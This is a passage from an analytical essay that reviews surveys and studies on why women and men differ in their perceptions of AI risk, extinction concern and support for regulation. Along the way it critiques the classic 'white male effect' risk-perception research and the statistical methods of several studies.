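 asked the same sample both kinds of question. Men were 18 points more likely than women to feel positive about AI, but when respondents could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, 17% of women and 16% of men picked robots or AI. A low opinion of AI is therefore a poor proxy for fear of catastrophe, and using it as one would greatly exaggerate the gender gap in that fear.

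When a question makes people choose between dangers, their answer on AI depends on how they see the alternatives. In the 2025 poll, 27% of men and 17% of women picked an asteroid or meteor. If men use more of their three choices on exotic dangers, they might pick AI less often than women who consider it equally likely.

In the summer of 2024, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down, without suggested answers, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, far behind climate change (58%) and nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction (42%). Men were more likely than women to name nuclear weapons and less likely to name climate change. They also tended to name AI more often, but the data were equally compatible with no difference. Only about 130 respondents would have named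 AI, too few to compare women and men precisely.

An American poll from April 2023 hints at the same direction. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked 2,444 people for the single most likely cause of extinction, and estimated that only 4% of the public would choose AI. Republicans chose AI more often than Democrats (6% against 3%), and men differed from women in much the same way. If anything, men may think of AI as a cause of extinction slightly more often than women do. Both results are too weak to show that the usual gap is reversed, and public opinion has changed a good deal since.

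Clearer Thinking's study included concern about superintelligence, which it defined as AI that far surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilization, possibly to humanity's harm. Travis M. reports no link between this concern and gender. But the report leaves out any correlation of 0.15 or below, and in a sample of 400 a correlation could easily be off by 0.1. The true correlation might be zero, or about as strong as the one for autonomous weapons.

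Men and women who give the same answer about extinction may still hold different beliefs. Elsey and Moss point out that people who say they are "concerned" about extinction may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction but rarely thinks about it, while a woman thinks the chance is 2% but finds the idea dreadful. Both might answer "somewhat concerned." In Elsey and Moss's 2023 poll, women were more skeptical than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, so women may consider extinction less likely but worry about it more. Testing this would require asking the same people for both a probability and a level of worry.

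The AI safety field attracts people who are very worried, so the share of each gender that is very concerned matters more here than average concern. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 20% of women and 16% of men were very concerned about extinction. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, women would be about 56% of the very concerned, though sampling error means the share could be anywhere from a little under half to well over 60%. Women are about 10% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey, so a lack of worry about extinction among women does not explain why so few of them work on alignment. The comparison is imperfect because ticking "very concerned" in an online poll takes much less commitment than changing careers.

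### Likelihood and priority

People can think a disaster is likely without treating it as a priority. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters around the start of June (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). About 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

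Subtracting that quarter from the 27% leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top issues. They are only about a third of the 6% who gave AI that priority, and the rest were presumably thinking of jobs, children, privacy or something else. So ranking AI as an important issue is no better a sign of fearing extinction than disliking AI is.

That 2% is the part of the public whose views most resemble those of the AI safety community, so its sex ratio would be very informative. But it amounts to only about 60 people in this sample. If half of them were women, the margin of error on that share would be about 13 points in either direction. A pollster would need a sample many times larger to tell whether women or men are more likely to combine the two views.

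Jain suggests that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Earlier data fit this explanation. In their April 2023 poll, Elsey and Moss estimated that 22% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, but that 72% worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. This everyday worry varied relatively little across demographic groups. If the gender gap were mainly a difference in active anxiety, it should have been easy to see in this measure.

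The problem remains when surveys ask for a probability. In a June 2023 survey, about 2,400 Americans estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (Rethink Priorities, 2023). The mean answer was 26% and the median was 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean upward. Future comparisons of women and men should therefore report medians or the whole distribution. If a few more women than men answered "90%", the means could differ even if typical women and men agreed.

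### Pausing and regulating AI

Women have been more willing than men to slow AI down. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose one. Some technology leaders had called for such a pause in an open letter a few weeks earlier. Men were about 1.5 times as likely as women to oppose a pause, which implies that roughly 30% of men and 20% of women opposed one. Women were also more likely to want a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

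The same women were more doubtful than men that AI would surpass human intelligence. People can evidently support a pause without believing in superintelligence, which most scenarios of AI-caused extinction involve. They might want to protect jobs or schools, or feel that the technology seems to be arriving before anyone is ready. Advocates who count all support for a pause as agreement with their view of extinction risk therefore overestimate that agreement, especially among women.

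By 2026 there was little visible gender gap in support for AI regulation in general. In YouGov's poll, 76% of both women and men wanted AI to be more regulated. On more detailed questions, women favored the stricter option in some cases and men did in others. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from a think tank that favors stronger rules for AI, reports the views of 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. The table gives the share who chose the stricter option, first among everyone and then among people with an opinion.

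| Stricter option | Women | Men | Women with an opinion | Men with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government safety testing of AI models | 55% | 64% | 71% | 74% |
| Formal safety review before release | 61% | 69% | 77% | 77% |
| Required review instead of voluntary review | 64% | 65% | 79% | 71% |
| Safety review instead of a focus on rapid development | 71% | 66% | 84% | 73% |
| Safety review instead of light-touch oversight | 71% | 65% | 84% | 71% |
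| Government-led instead of company-led standards | 63% | 61% | 77% | 67% |

Women's lower support for safety rules in the first two rows mainly reflects that they were far more likely than men to be unsure. They were about as likely as men to oppose government testing (23% against 22%) and slightly less likely to oppose formal review (18% against 21%). Among people with an opinion, the gap in support for testing shrinks to about 3 points and the gap for formal review disappears. Leaving out the unsure assumes that they would divide the same way as everyone else, which nobody can check, but counting them as opponents would clearly be wrong.

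In the other rows, respondents chose between two approaches, and women were less likely than men to choose the more permissive one. Light-touch oversight was preferred by 14% of women and 27% of men, and 19% of women and 30% of men wanted companies to lead on safety standards. Women differed from men more in their reluctance to leave AI companies to themselves than in their support for government involvement.

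Women's support for testing was nine points lower than men's, and differences in party affiliation account for less than one point of that gap. Women in the sample were more likely than men to be Democrats, and Democrats backed testing less than Republicans did (56% against 65%).

The gap is more consistent when a policy would expand the use of AI. In the Californian survey that George and Manalese report, men were about twice as likely as women to support the government using AI for personal or community decisions (16% against 8%), and more likely to support its use in safety and emergency services (23% against 15%). Men were also more likely to favor mandatory AI education in schools (53% against 38%).

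## The white male effect and what explains it

By 1994, dozens of studies had found that women were more worried than men about many hazards. A survey of Americans that year suggested that the gap was mainly between white men and everyone else. The rival explanations for this white male effect have different implications for a mostly male technical community. If men are less fearful by nature, such a community should underrate most dangers. If men instead play down only the dangers of activities that give them status, its members should underrate a danger only when they get status from the activity that causes it.

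### How researchers found the effect

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) analyzed telephone interviews with 1,512 Americans from the winter of 1992–93. Respondents rated the health risk to the American public from each of 25 hazards, including nuclear power, smoking and radon in homes, on a scale from 1 (almost none) to 4 (high).

White men rated all 25 hazards significantly lower than white women did, and their ratings differed significantly from nonwhite men's on 20. Nonwhite men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress. The gender gap therefore seemed confined to white people.

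That conclusion was a little too strong, because the sample included only 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women. With groups that small, a gender gap had to be about two and a half times as large as one among white respondents to be statistically significant. *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk* (Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic, 2004) used a 1997–98 survey with 520 nonwhite respondents. Nonwhite women rated 10 of 19 hazards as significantly riskier than nonwhite men did, though only 2 under a stricter statistical test. Nonwhite Americans may have a gender gap too, but a smaller one.

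Many white men rated the hazards much as other people did. To isolate those who did not, Flynn and colleagues set aside white men one at a time, starting with the lowest average rating, until the average for the remaining white men matched everyone else's. They set aside 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%. The table compares these men's views with those of all other respondents.

| View or characteristic | Low-risk white men | Everyone else |
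|---|---|---|
| Trusts the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants | 63% | 40% |
| Trusts government and industry to manage technological risks | 48% | 31% |
| Opposes letting local residents close a badly run nuclear plant | 50% | 25% |
| Accepts that society may impose very small risks without consent | 32% | 21% |
| Thinks the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights | 43% | 31% |
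| Rejects the idea that the world needs a more equal distribution of wealth | 43% | 31% |
| Is politically conservative | 48% | 33% |
| Has a college degree | 43% | 26% |

The men who rated risks as low trusted experts and authorities more and were less enthusiastic about giving ordinary citizens a say. They were also more skeptical of equality, although most did not think equal rights had gone too far.

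Removing the lowest scorers raises the average of any group, so this method would find an unusually fearless minority in almost any data. Its result therefore doesn't show that such a minority created the whole effect. In the 1994 survey, the correlation between being a white man and the average risk rating had a magnitude of about 0.33, equivalent to a gap of roughly 0.7 standard deviations between white men and everyone else (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average).

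Suppose white men included no distinct low-scoring minority, and their scores formed an ordinary bell curve centered 0.7 standard deviations below everyone else's. Removing the lowest fraction *p* of a bell curve raises its average by φ(*z*)/(1 − *p*) standard deviations, where *z* is the cutoff and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard curve at that point. Closing the gap would therefore require removing the lowest-scoring 44% or so of white men. Flynn and colleagues removed 40%, so a general tendency among white men explains their result nearly as well as a distinct group does. Low ratings were not unique to white men either. Another 124 respondents, 101 of them white women, scored lower than the highest scorer in the low-risk group.

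In *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) followed up with the 1997–98 survey that Satterfield and colleagues also used. White men again stood apart, but Finucane and colleagues concluded that the difference between white men and other people was more complex than they had first thought. Nonwhite women stood out at the other extreme, with higher risk ratings than most other groups. The low-risk group also made up a larger share of white men in this survey, 48%. Finucane and colleagues put the share in the original study at 30%, although that study's own numbers imply 40%. This variation is another reason to doubt that the low-risk men are a distinct type of person.

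### Power, vulnerability and trust

Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may judge hazards to be smaller because they run and profit from many of the activities that cause them. Women and nonwhite men have less control over hazards, gain less from them and may be more vulnerable to harm. The 1994 survey could not test this idea.

Satterfield and colleagues tested the part about vulnerability. They asked people questions such as whether they often felt discriminated against, had little control over risks to their health, or were missing out on economic growth. They also asked whether minority communities had to put up with more pollution and hazardous facilities. People who felt vulnerable and saw this kind of injustice rated nearly every hazard as more dangerous.

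The researchers used regression to test whether these feelings explained the gaps between groups. Regression estimates how strongly one characteristic is associated with risk ratings when others are held constant. Accounting for vulnerability and injustice reduced the coefficient for race from 0.22 to 0.10 and the coefficient for gender from 0.28 to 0.24, where zero would mean no relationship. The two factors therefore accounted for more than half of the racial gap but only about a seventh of the gender gap.

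About half of nonwhite respondents said they often felt discriminated against, compared with 21% of white women and 18% of white men. Because white women reported this feeling only slightly more often than white men, it can't explain much of the difference between them.

Actual exposure to danger may matter more than a general sense of vulnerability. Satterfield and colleagues cite research by Greenberg and Schneider, who found no gender gap in concern among people in neighborhoods with several serious hazards. The white men in the 1997–98 survey who felt most vulnerable and saw the most injustice also rated risks much as other people did, but there were only 34 of them.

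Trust is harder to assess as an explanation. White men who rated risks as low trusted nuclear engineers more than other people did, but this may be because they already thought nuclear plants were safe. In the follow-up survey, white men had only qualified trust in the institutions that manage risks, and a stronger preference than others for controlling risks themselves. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, accept that political powerlessness and distrust of the authorities contribute to the gaps, but point out that gender and race still predict risk ratings after researchers account for these factors.

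### Biology, upbringing and knowledge of science

Some researchers have proposed that women worry more because they give birth, or because society raises them to care for others. Flynn and colleagues objected that biological differences should apply to nonwhite people as well, yet nonwhite men and women gave similar risk ratings. Kahan and colleagues made the same objection to the caregiving explanation, since African-American men rate risks much as women do but are presumably no more disposed to care for others than white men are.

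These objections count against the idea that being female raises concern equally in every group, but they don't rule out an influence from biology or upbringing. Nonwhite men might be less cautious by temperament than nonwhite women but have more reason than white men to worry about pollution, which could hide the difference in temperament. Still, the gender gap among black Americans varies by subject. In a 2004 survey by Kahan and colleagues, black men and women rated environmental risks almost identically, but black women rated guns as more dangerous than black men did. Social roles can explain that variation more easily than a general caution among women.

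Two findings are evidence against the idea that women worry more because they know less science. Women also gave higher ratings to hazards that take little technical knowledge to understand, such as alcohol. And when Flynn and colleagues controlled for education, income, age, politics, perceived control over health risks and several other characteristics, the coefficient for being a white man fell only from 0.33 to 0.31. A better test is to compare female and male scientists.

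### Scientists and other experts

*Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic, 1997) surveyed randomly selected members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, all from its biological or physical science sections. The men saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than the women, and neither scientific training nor attitudes toward nature and technology explained the gap. Life scientists also saw more risk than physical scientists, in addition to the difference between men and women.

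Toxicologists showed a similar gap. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) analyzed questionnaires completed by 312 members of the British Toxicology Society, two-thirds of them men. Women were more likely than men to rate 27 of 29 hazards as a moderate or high risk. They were also more likely to agree that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans, so the gap extended to professional judgments. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a survey of Canadian toxicologists, likewise found that technical judgments varied with gender, employer and general outlook on society.

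Part of the gap among British toxicologists may come from where they worked. Academics tended to see the most risk, and women were 38% of the academic respondents but only 23% of those from industry. Slovic and colleagues did not separate the effect of gender from that of employer. Anyone comparing men and women within AI safety faces the same problem, because people at AI companies may think differently from people at universities or charities.

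Expertise may reduce the gap most on questions that experts can answer. Slovic (1999), in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, argues that values and worldviews influence scientists' opinions about risk, particularly at the limits of their expertise. The British results fit this idea only loosely. The gaps were largest for nuclear waste and nuclear reactors, and there was no gap for workplace chemical pollution, which is closer to most toxicologists' work. But the gaps were also large for outdoor air pollution and secondhand smoke. If Slovic is right, technical skill should do little to remove a gender gap in estimates of extinction risk, since nobody has much relevant experience.

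As a counterexample, *Expert vs. public perception of population health risks in Canada* (Krewski, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2004 survey of 75 physicians and 50 toxicologists in which women and men rated 30 hazards nearly the same, averaging 2.71 and 2.67 on a four-point scale. The sample included only about 42 women, so the margin of error on that difference is roughly 0.12 points. There could have been a modest gap in either direction, but not a large one.

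Female toxicologists in Canada had tended to give higher ratings than their male colleagues in 1993, so the gap may have narrowed. But the two surveys are not directly comparable, because physicians dominated the later one and its list of hazards included obesity, poverty and physical inactivity. The physicians were also a small, self-selected group, recruited through 1,500 questionnaires in a medical newsletter. The older studies are stronger evidence that a gender gap can persist despite scientific training, though the later one gives some reason to doubt that it always does.

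### Identity-protective cognition

Kahan and colleagues proposed that people credit or dismiss claims of danger according to whether those claims threaten their group or way of life, which they call identity-protective cognition. For example, a man who earns respect by running a factory has a reason to doubt that factories are poisoning the river. If the claim is true, his achievements look less admirable and the government may restrict his business. He may sincerely find the evidence weak, and trust friends who find it weak too.

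To test the theory, the researchers interviewed 1,844 American adults by telephone in the summer of 2004. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005), an early draft that they later revised substantially, reports the results. Respondents were placed on two scales based on their reactions to 32 statements. One scale ran from egalitarian to hierarchical, with hierarchical people more comfortable with differences in rank and with traditional roles. The other ran from communitarian to individualist, depending on whether people thought society or individuals should be responsible for meeting people's needs. The researchers split respondents at the median of each scale, which produced four groups.

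They expected white men who were both hierarchical and individualist to be the most dismissive of environmental and gun risks, because industry, authority and gun ownership give these men status. They expected hierarchical women to be the most worried about the health risks of abortion, because they thought these women would see abortion as belittling motherhood. The table shows the draft's figures for the gender gap among white respondents, calculated as women's average rating minus men's.

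| Worldview | Share of white men | Environmental risk | Gun risk | Abortion risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 49% | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 19% | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 13% | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 20% | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.09 |

As the theory predicts, gender gaps were widest among hierarchical people and not statistically significant among egalitarian communitarians. But among egalitarian individualists, women still rated environmental and gun risks significantly higher than men did.

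Kahan and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that hierarchical white men accounted for all the differences by sex and race in environmental concern. When their regression treated these men separately, the coefficient for being female fell from 0.14 to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. But about two-thirds of the white men in the sample counted as hierarchical, and setting aside most white men would shrink a white male effect whatever its cause. Controlling for everyone's worldview instead reduced the coefficient only to 0.11. The steady narrowing of the gap from the top of the table to the bottom is better evidence for the theory.

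The abortion results count against the idea that some people are simply fearless. Hierarchical respondents worried least about the environment and guns but most about the dangers of abortion. On guns, hierarchical and individualist respondents dismissed the danger that weak laws would lead to more violence but took seriously the danger that strict laws would leave people defenseless.

More generally, men who see little risk in one activity can be expected to see more in another if their commitments require it. Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project predicts that hierarchical individualist white men, who are fewer than one in six Americans, will worry about regulations and private activities that threaten their roles. It reports that survey data from 2013 supported this, and that there was no meaningful gender or racial gap in concern about climate change among everyone else.

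The theory has a few weaknesses. Black respondents rated abortion as riskier than white respondents with similar worldviews did. Kahan and colleagues attributed this to black egalitarians' more traditional views of gender roles, but they worked out that explanation after seeing the data. They also measured people's values and fears at the same time, so they could not observe anyone rejecting evidence to protect an identity. In the draft, they left the psychological mechanism for later experiments.

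The effect is also not limited to white men, despite its name. Kahan and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Palmer in which Taiwanese-American men, like white men, rated health and technology risks as low, while Taiwanese-American women did not. The Taiwanese-American men also favored individualist over egalitarian values, which is compatible with an explanation based on worldviews. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that low ratings come from belonging to the dominant racial group.

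### Predictions for a mostly male, left-leaning community

The AI safety community is mostly male but largely left-leaning, so hierarchical individualists are probably rare in it. If the results on the environment and guns carry over to AI, the gender gap in concern about AI should be smaller in the community than in the general public. Some gap may remain, particularly if many members are egalitarian individualists, who favor equality but want people to be left to run their own lives. In the 2004 survey, the gender gaps among egalitarian individualists were half to two-thirds as large as among hierarchical individualists. Newer surveys have begun to test whether cultural values affect attitudes to AI in the same way.

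However, identity-protective cognition can arise from a person's career as well as their politics. An executive who has built a career on selling AI has a reason to doubt that it is dangerous. A researcher whose reputation rests on warning about extinction has the opposite incentive, and may accept weak evidence of danger too readily or dismiss good evidence that the danger is small. This applies to women in the field as much as to men. If the theory is right, the community is most likely to err by being too concerned about extinction, and recruiting more women into the same jobs would not correct this.

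The same researchers might also resist the argument that extinction risk distracts from present-day harms, because accepting it would make their own work seem less important. Outsiders could easily mistake that resistance for men's lack of interest in discrimination or deepfakes. One way to tell is to check whether women who work on extinction risk resist the argument too.

Members of the AI safety community who work for AI companies have mixed incentives, since they may gain status both from warning about AI and from their employer's success. Slovic and colleagues describe an earlier American survey that asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical causes cancer in humans. Only 22% of toxicologists in industry agreed, compared with 49% in universities and 53% in government. The difference was much smaller in Britain (30%, 39%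 and 35%). Safety researchers at AI companies might similarly play down the harms of their employers' current products while taking extinction seriously.

The explanation based on power is that people see less danger in technologies they control and profit from. If so, men who help build AI should be relatively unworried about it, whatever their politics. The high estimates of extinction risk among the field's leaders count against a simple version of this view. The explanation is more plausible for harms that fall mainly on other people, such as sexual deepfakes, whose victims are mostly women.

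## Why women and men differ about AI

The best-supported explanation for women's more negative view of AI is that they react more strongly than men to uncertain outcomes, but nobody has shown that this accounts for most of the gap. Differences in jobs, values and experience with AI may also contribute, though the evidence for each is weaker. The cause matters for judging the AI safety community because only some causes would still apply to women who join the field. A woman who becomes an alignment researcher has experience with AI and no longer does clerical work that AI might replace, but she may still dislike uncertain outcomes as much as she did before.

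### Risk aversion

In *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues attribute the gap to women's greater risk aversion and greater exposure to harm from AI. Risk aversion is a preference for a certain outcome over a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. The full study, published in PNAS Nexus in January 2026, uses a November 2023 survey of 3,049 Americans and Canadians from YouGov's opt-in panel.

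In a survey covered by The Brighter Side's *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. These averages are adjusted for age, education, country and whether respondents passed a check on the survey's experiment, so those differences don't explain the gap.

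The gap of 0.49 points is 11% of the men's average but only 5% of the scale. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) says women are about 11% more likely than men to think the risks outweigh the benefits, which doesn't follow from the averages. Both averages are slightly below the midpoint of 5, so neither sex agreed with the statement on balance. The gap is about as large as the one in attitudes to trade. Women tend to be more protectionist, and researchers have long considered risk aversion part of the reason.

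To measure risk aversion, the researchers offered a hypothetical choice between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. The gamble also pays $1,000 on average, so people who prefer the guaranteed money are avoiding the risk itself. Women chose the guaranteed money more often than men did, whatever their level of education. Women and men who chose the gamble saw about the same amount of risk in AI, and the gap appeared only among people who chose the guaranteed $1,000.

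This result supports a role for risk aversion, but it doesn't fit the simplest version of the explanation, that women see more risk in AI only because more of them are risk-averse. If that were so, risk-averse women and men should have given the same ratings. For example, if 75% of women and 60% of men took the guaranteed money, and people who took it rated AI one point riskier than those who didn't, the difference in risk aversion would explain 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 points, less than a third of the gap. The rest would have to come from differences between women and men who made the same choice.

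The lottery question may be too crude to measure those differences. A person who barely prefers the guaranteed $1,000 counts as risk-averse, and so does one who would accept a guaranteed $400 to avoid the gamble. If more women are like the second person, risk aversion could explain more of the gap than the question shows. Risk-averse women may also have other reasons to worry about AI.

### The experiment on job gains

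Borwein and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting the data. Respondents read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers varied the chance that the technology would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% down to 30%, and measured support for adopting it on a five-point scale.

Women and men supported AI adoption about equally when job gains were guaranteed. When the chance of gains was 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 and men's 2.98, so women's support fell about 0.35 points further than men's.

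The experiment is better evidence than the survey comparison because women and men saw the same odds and still reacted differently. In an ordinary poll, women might be more negative because they think job losses are more likely. A general dislike of AI or of companies would also be a poor explanation for the difference, because it should have lowered women's support even when the job gains were certain.

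The experiment doesn't quite establish Magistro's conclusion that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty", because lower odds of success also mean a worse result on average. If success adds 100 jobs and failure destroys 100, a 100% chance of success adds 100 jobs, while a 30% chance adds an average of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40 jobs. Even someone who didn't mind risk would have a good reason to withdraw support. Women may have reacted more strongly than men to the likely loss of jobs, and not to the uncertainty.

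A further experiment could separate the two by comparing that gamble with a certain loss of 40 jobs. If women were less supportive than men even when the loss was certain, aversion to uncertainty could not be the whole explanation. Testing more probabilities would also help. A gamble with two possible results is most uncertain at 50%, so a gap caused purely by uncertainty should be widest near that point and shrink as the chance of failure rises further.

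In the same experiment, women's support for government intervention depended on how likely job gains were, while men's barely changed, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*. Women may therefore see regulation as a remedy for a specific danger, while men's views on it may depend more on their general politics.

These results probably do not extend to extinction, because the polls find almost no gender gap in worry about it. Extinction is among the most uncertain of AI's possible effects, so women would worry about it much more than men if they were averse to every kind of uncertainty about AI. People may react to uncertainty about jobs because they can easily picture losing one, while extinction seems too remote to provoke the same caution.

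Women also seem to expect fewer benefits from AI. When Borwein and colleagues asked what AI's benefits were, women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know, and 2 to 3 points more likely to say they weren't sure or that there were none. Men more often named efficiency, productivity and advances in medicine and science. People who can't think of a benefit may reasonably conclude that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, even if they aren't especially averse to risk.

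### Exposure to harm

Women hold a large share of administrative, clerical and service jobs, many of which AI might automate. Borwein and colleagues measured this exposure mainly by education, assuming that people with degrees can adapt more easily. People without degrees saw more risk in AI, but women with degrees still saw more risk than men with degrees. The 0.49-point gap already adjusts for education, so exposure measured this way accounts for none of it.

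Education is a rough measure of exposure to AI, since a female administrator and a male engineer may both have degrees. The researchers also assessed exposure job by job. They found that women were more exposed than men both in jobs that AI could replace and in jobs it could make more productive. Yet Fortune (2026) reports that women saw more risk than men in both kinds of job. Among risk-averse people, men's views also depended somewhat more on their own exposure than women's did. The opposite would be more likely if women's worry came mainly from their jobs.

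Another survey gives little support to the idea that fear for their own jobs explains women's attitudes. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compares 1,151 men and women on nine kinds of anxiety about AI. Men were slightly more anxious about AI replacing jobs (an average of 2.95 against 2.83), while women were slightly more afraid of machines revolting against people (3.10 against 2.95). Both gaps are about an eighth of a standard deviation. With nine comparisons, one or two gaps of this size could easily be due to chance, so the survey is evidence against a large gap in either fear but only weak evidence that a small one exists.

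Some harms from AI fall more directly on women. *Women are more sceptical of AI than men* (Ulea, 2026) lists sexually explicit deepfakes among the harms that have disproportionately affected women. Even women who haven't been victims have a reason for concern, because anyone with a photograph of a woman could make a deepfake of her. Biased hiring software is another such harm. A study by three American universities, described by The Washington Times (2025), found that women were more concerned than men about the use of AI in decisions, particularly at work.

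No one seems to have estimated how much these harms contribute to the overall gap. They could easily make women more worried about deepfakes or biased hiring, but it is less obvious why they would make women doubt that AI will help the economy. Fear also doesn't match exposure exactly. A British study by Enock and colleagues (2024) found that women were more afraid than men of online harm, although both had experienced it about equally often. But the measure of experience may miss differences in severity, since a sexual deepfake and a rude comment can both count as online harm.

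### Concern for society

Women might also worry more because they care more about what AI does to other people. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) argue that this concern helps explain why women use generative AI less than men. They analyzed 9,172 responses to a British government survey (4,225 from 2023 and 4,947 from 2024). About 15.5% of women and 20.9% of men used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week.

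The main measure of worry is an index of four yes-or-no items on whether a person sees AI as a risk to mental health, the environment, data privacy and jobs. The score is the share of items answered yes, so someone who sees a risk only to privacy and jobs would score 0.5. The average was about 0.2. Stephany and Duszynski intend the index to capture concern for society, though a person could easily choose privacy or jobs out of self-interest.

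They first compared generative AI use among people who named different risks. The table shows the shares of women and men who used generative AI for personal purposes at least weekly in 2024. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Risk that respondents named | Women | Men | Gap (points) | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 14.7% | 20.4% | 5.7 | 4,927 |
| Mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% | 19.5 | 490 |
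| Data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% | 9.2 | 1,205 |
| Climate | 18.7% | 27.8% | 9.1 | 426 |
| Job displacement | 11.9% | 18.7% | 6.9 | 1,864 |
| Bias | 15.8% | 22.2% | 6.4 | 676 |
| Loss of human agency | 10.6% | 15.9% | 5.3 | 1,400 |
| Disinformation | 12.4% | 16.0% | 3.6 | 1,402 |

The gender gap in AI use is by far the largest among people worried about mental health, although the main text of the study puts it at 16.8 points instead of 19.5. Stephany and Duszynski take this as a sign that worry deters women more than men. But women who worried about mental health used AI about as much as other women. The gap is wide because men with the same worry used AI much more than other men. Perhaps heavy users are more likely to notice AI's effects on mental health, or young men who know a lot about AI are more likely both to use it and to name this risk.

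The figures for privacy fit the authors' interpretation better. Women who worried about privacy used AI less than women in general, while men who worried about it did not use AI less than other men. But with samples of this size, the margin of error for the privacy gap is about 4 points, so that gap may be no wider than the gap among all respondents. The margin for the climate gap is about 8 points.

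The most striking figure in the study is a gender gap of more than 45 points among people who both worried about mental health and said they understood AI well. Stephany and Duszynski report results for such combined groups with as few as 50 people. If 25 women and 25 men answered, the margin of error could be as large as 28 points. The gap is probably real, but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

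The second part of the analysis uses random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they have a degree or a high worry score. Stephany and Duszynski built separate models for women and men in three age groups. Among adults aged 18 to 35, worry was the second most useful predictor of women's AI use and the fifth most useful for men's. Among people aged 36 to 50, it ranked first for both sexes, and among older people it ranked first for women and second for men.

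These rankings show that worry helps predict AI use, but not whether more worried people use AI more or less. The models were also only moderately accurate. Given a randomly chosen frequent user and another randomly chosen person, a model would score the frequent user higher 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Stephany and Duszynski matched people from 2023 with people from 2024 of the same sex and similar age, education and occupation. They then compared pairs in which the person from 2024 was more optimistic about AI's effect on society with pairs in which that person was not. Among young women, the share whose AI use was higher was 34% in the more optimistic pairs and 14% in the others. Among young men, the shares were 38% and 22%. Only the difference among women was statistically significant, but differences of 20 and 16 points are too similar to show that optimism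 matters more to women. The comparison also didn't follow the same individuals over time, and using AI may make people optimistic about it. Stephany and Duszynski acknowledge that it doesn't identify causes.

The study's own counts cast doubt on the idea that women worry more about these harms. In 2024, about 11% of women and 9% of men named mental health, and about 40% of women and 36% of men named jobs. Men were slightly more likely to name privacy and the environment. Averaged across the four items, women and men had nearly identical scores of about 0.20. But fewer women were optimistic about AI (about 35% against 44%), which matches other polls. Among optimists, women still used AI less than men did, though the gap narrowed from 5.7 points to 4.9. Pessimism therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap in use, and the study gives little reason to think that concern for society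 explains the gap in attitudes.

### Values

In research on older hazards, egalitarians and risk-averse people tend to be more worried about technology. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this holds for AI by surveying 3,524 American adults in spring 2021. The survey measured four values: individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and skepticism about technology. The paper's statistical model estimates how background and values relate to the benefits people expect from AI, and how all three relate to support for using it.

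Age, gender, income and other background characteristics explained about 13% of the variation in how much people expected to benefit personally from AI, and adding the four values raised this to 27%. As expected, individualists were more favorable to AI and people skeptical of technology were less favorable. But egalitarians and risk-averse people were also more favorable. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have thought automated systems would weaken unfair hierarchies.

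The result for risk aversion seems to contradict Borwein and colleagues, but they asked about a gamble for money, while O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about caution in everyday life. O'Shaughnessy's model also compares people who are equally skeptical of technology. If risk aversion makes people uneasy about technology, and this unease makes them oppose AI, the model would attribute most of that effect to skepticism. One of the skepticism items was "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", which is close to the attitude the study was trying to explain.

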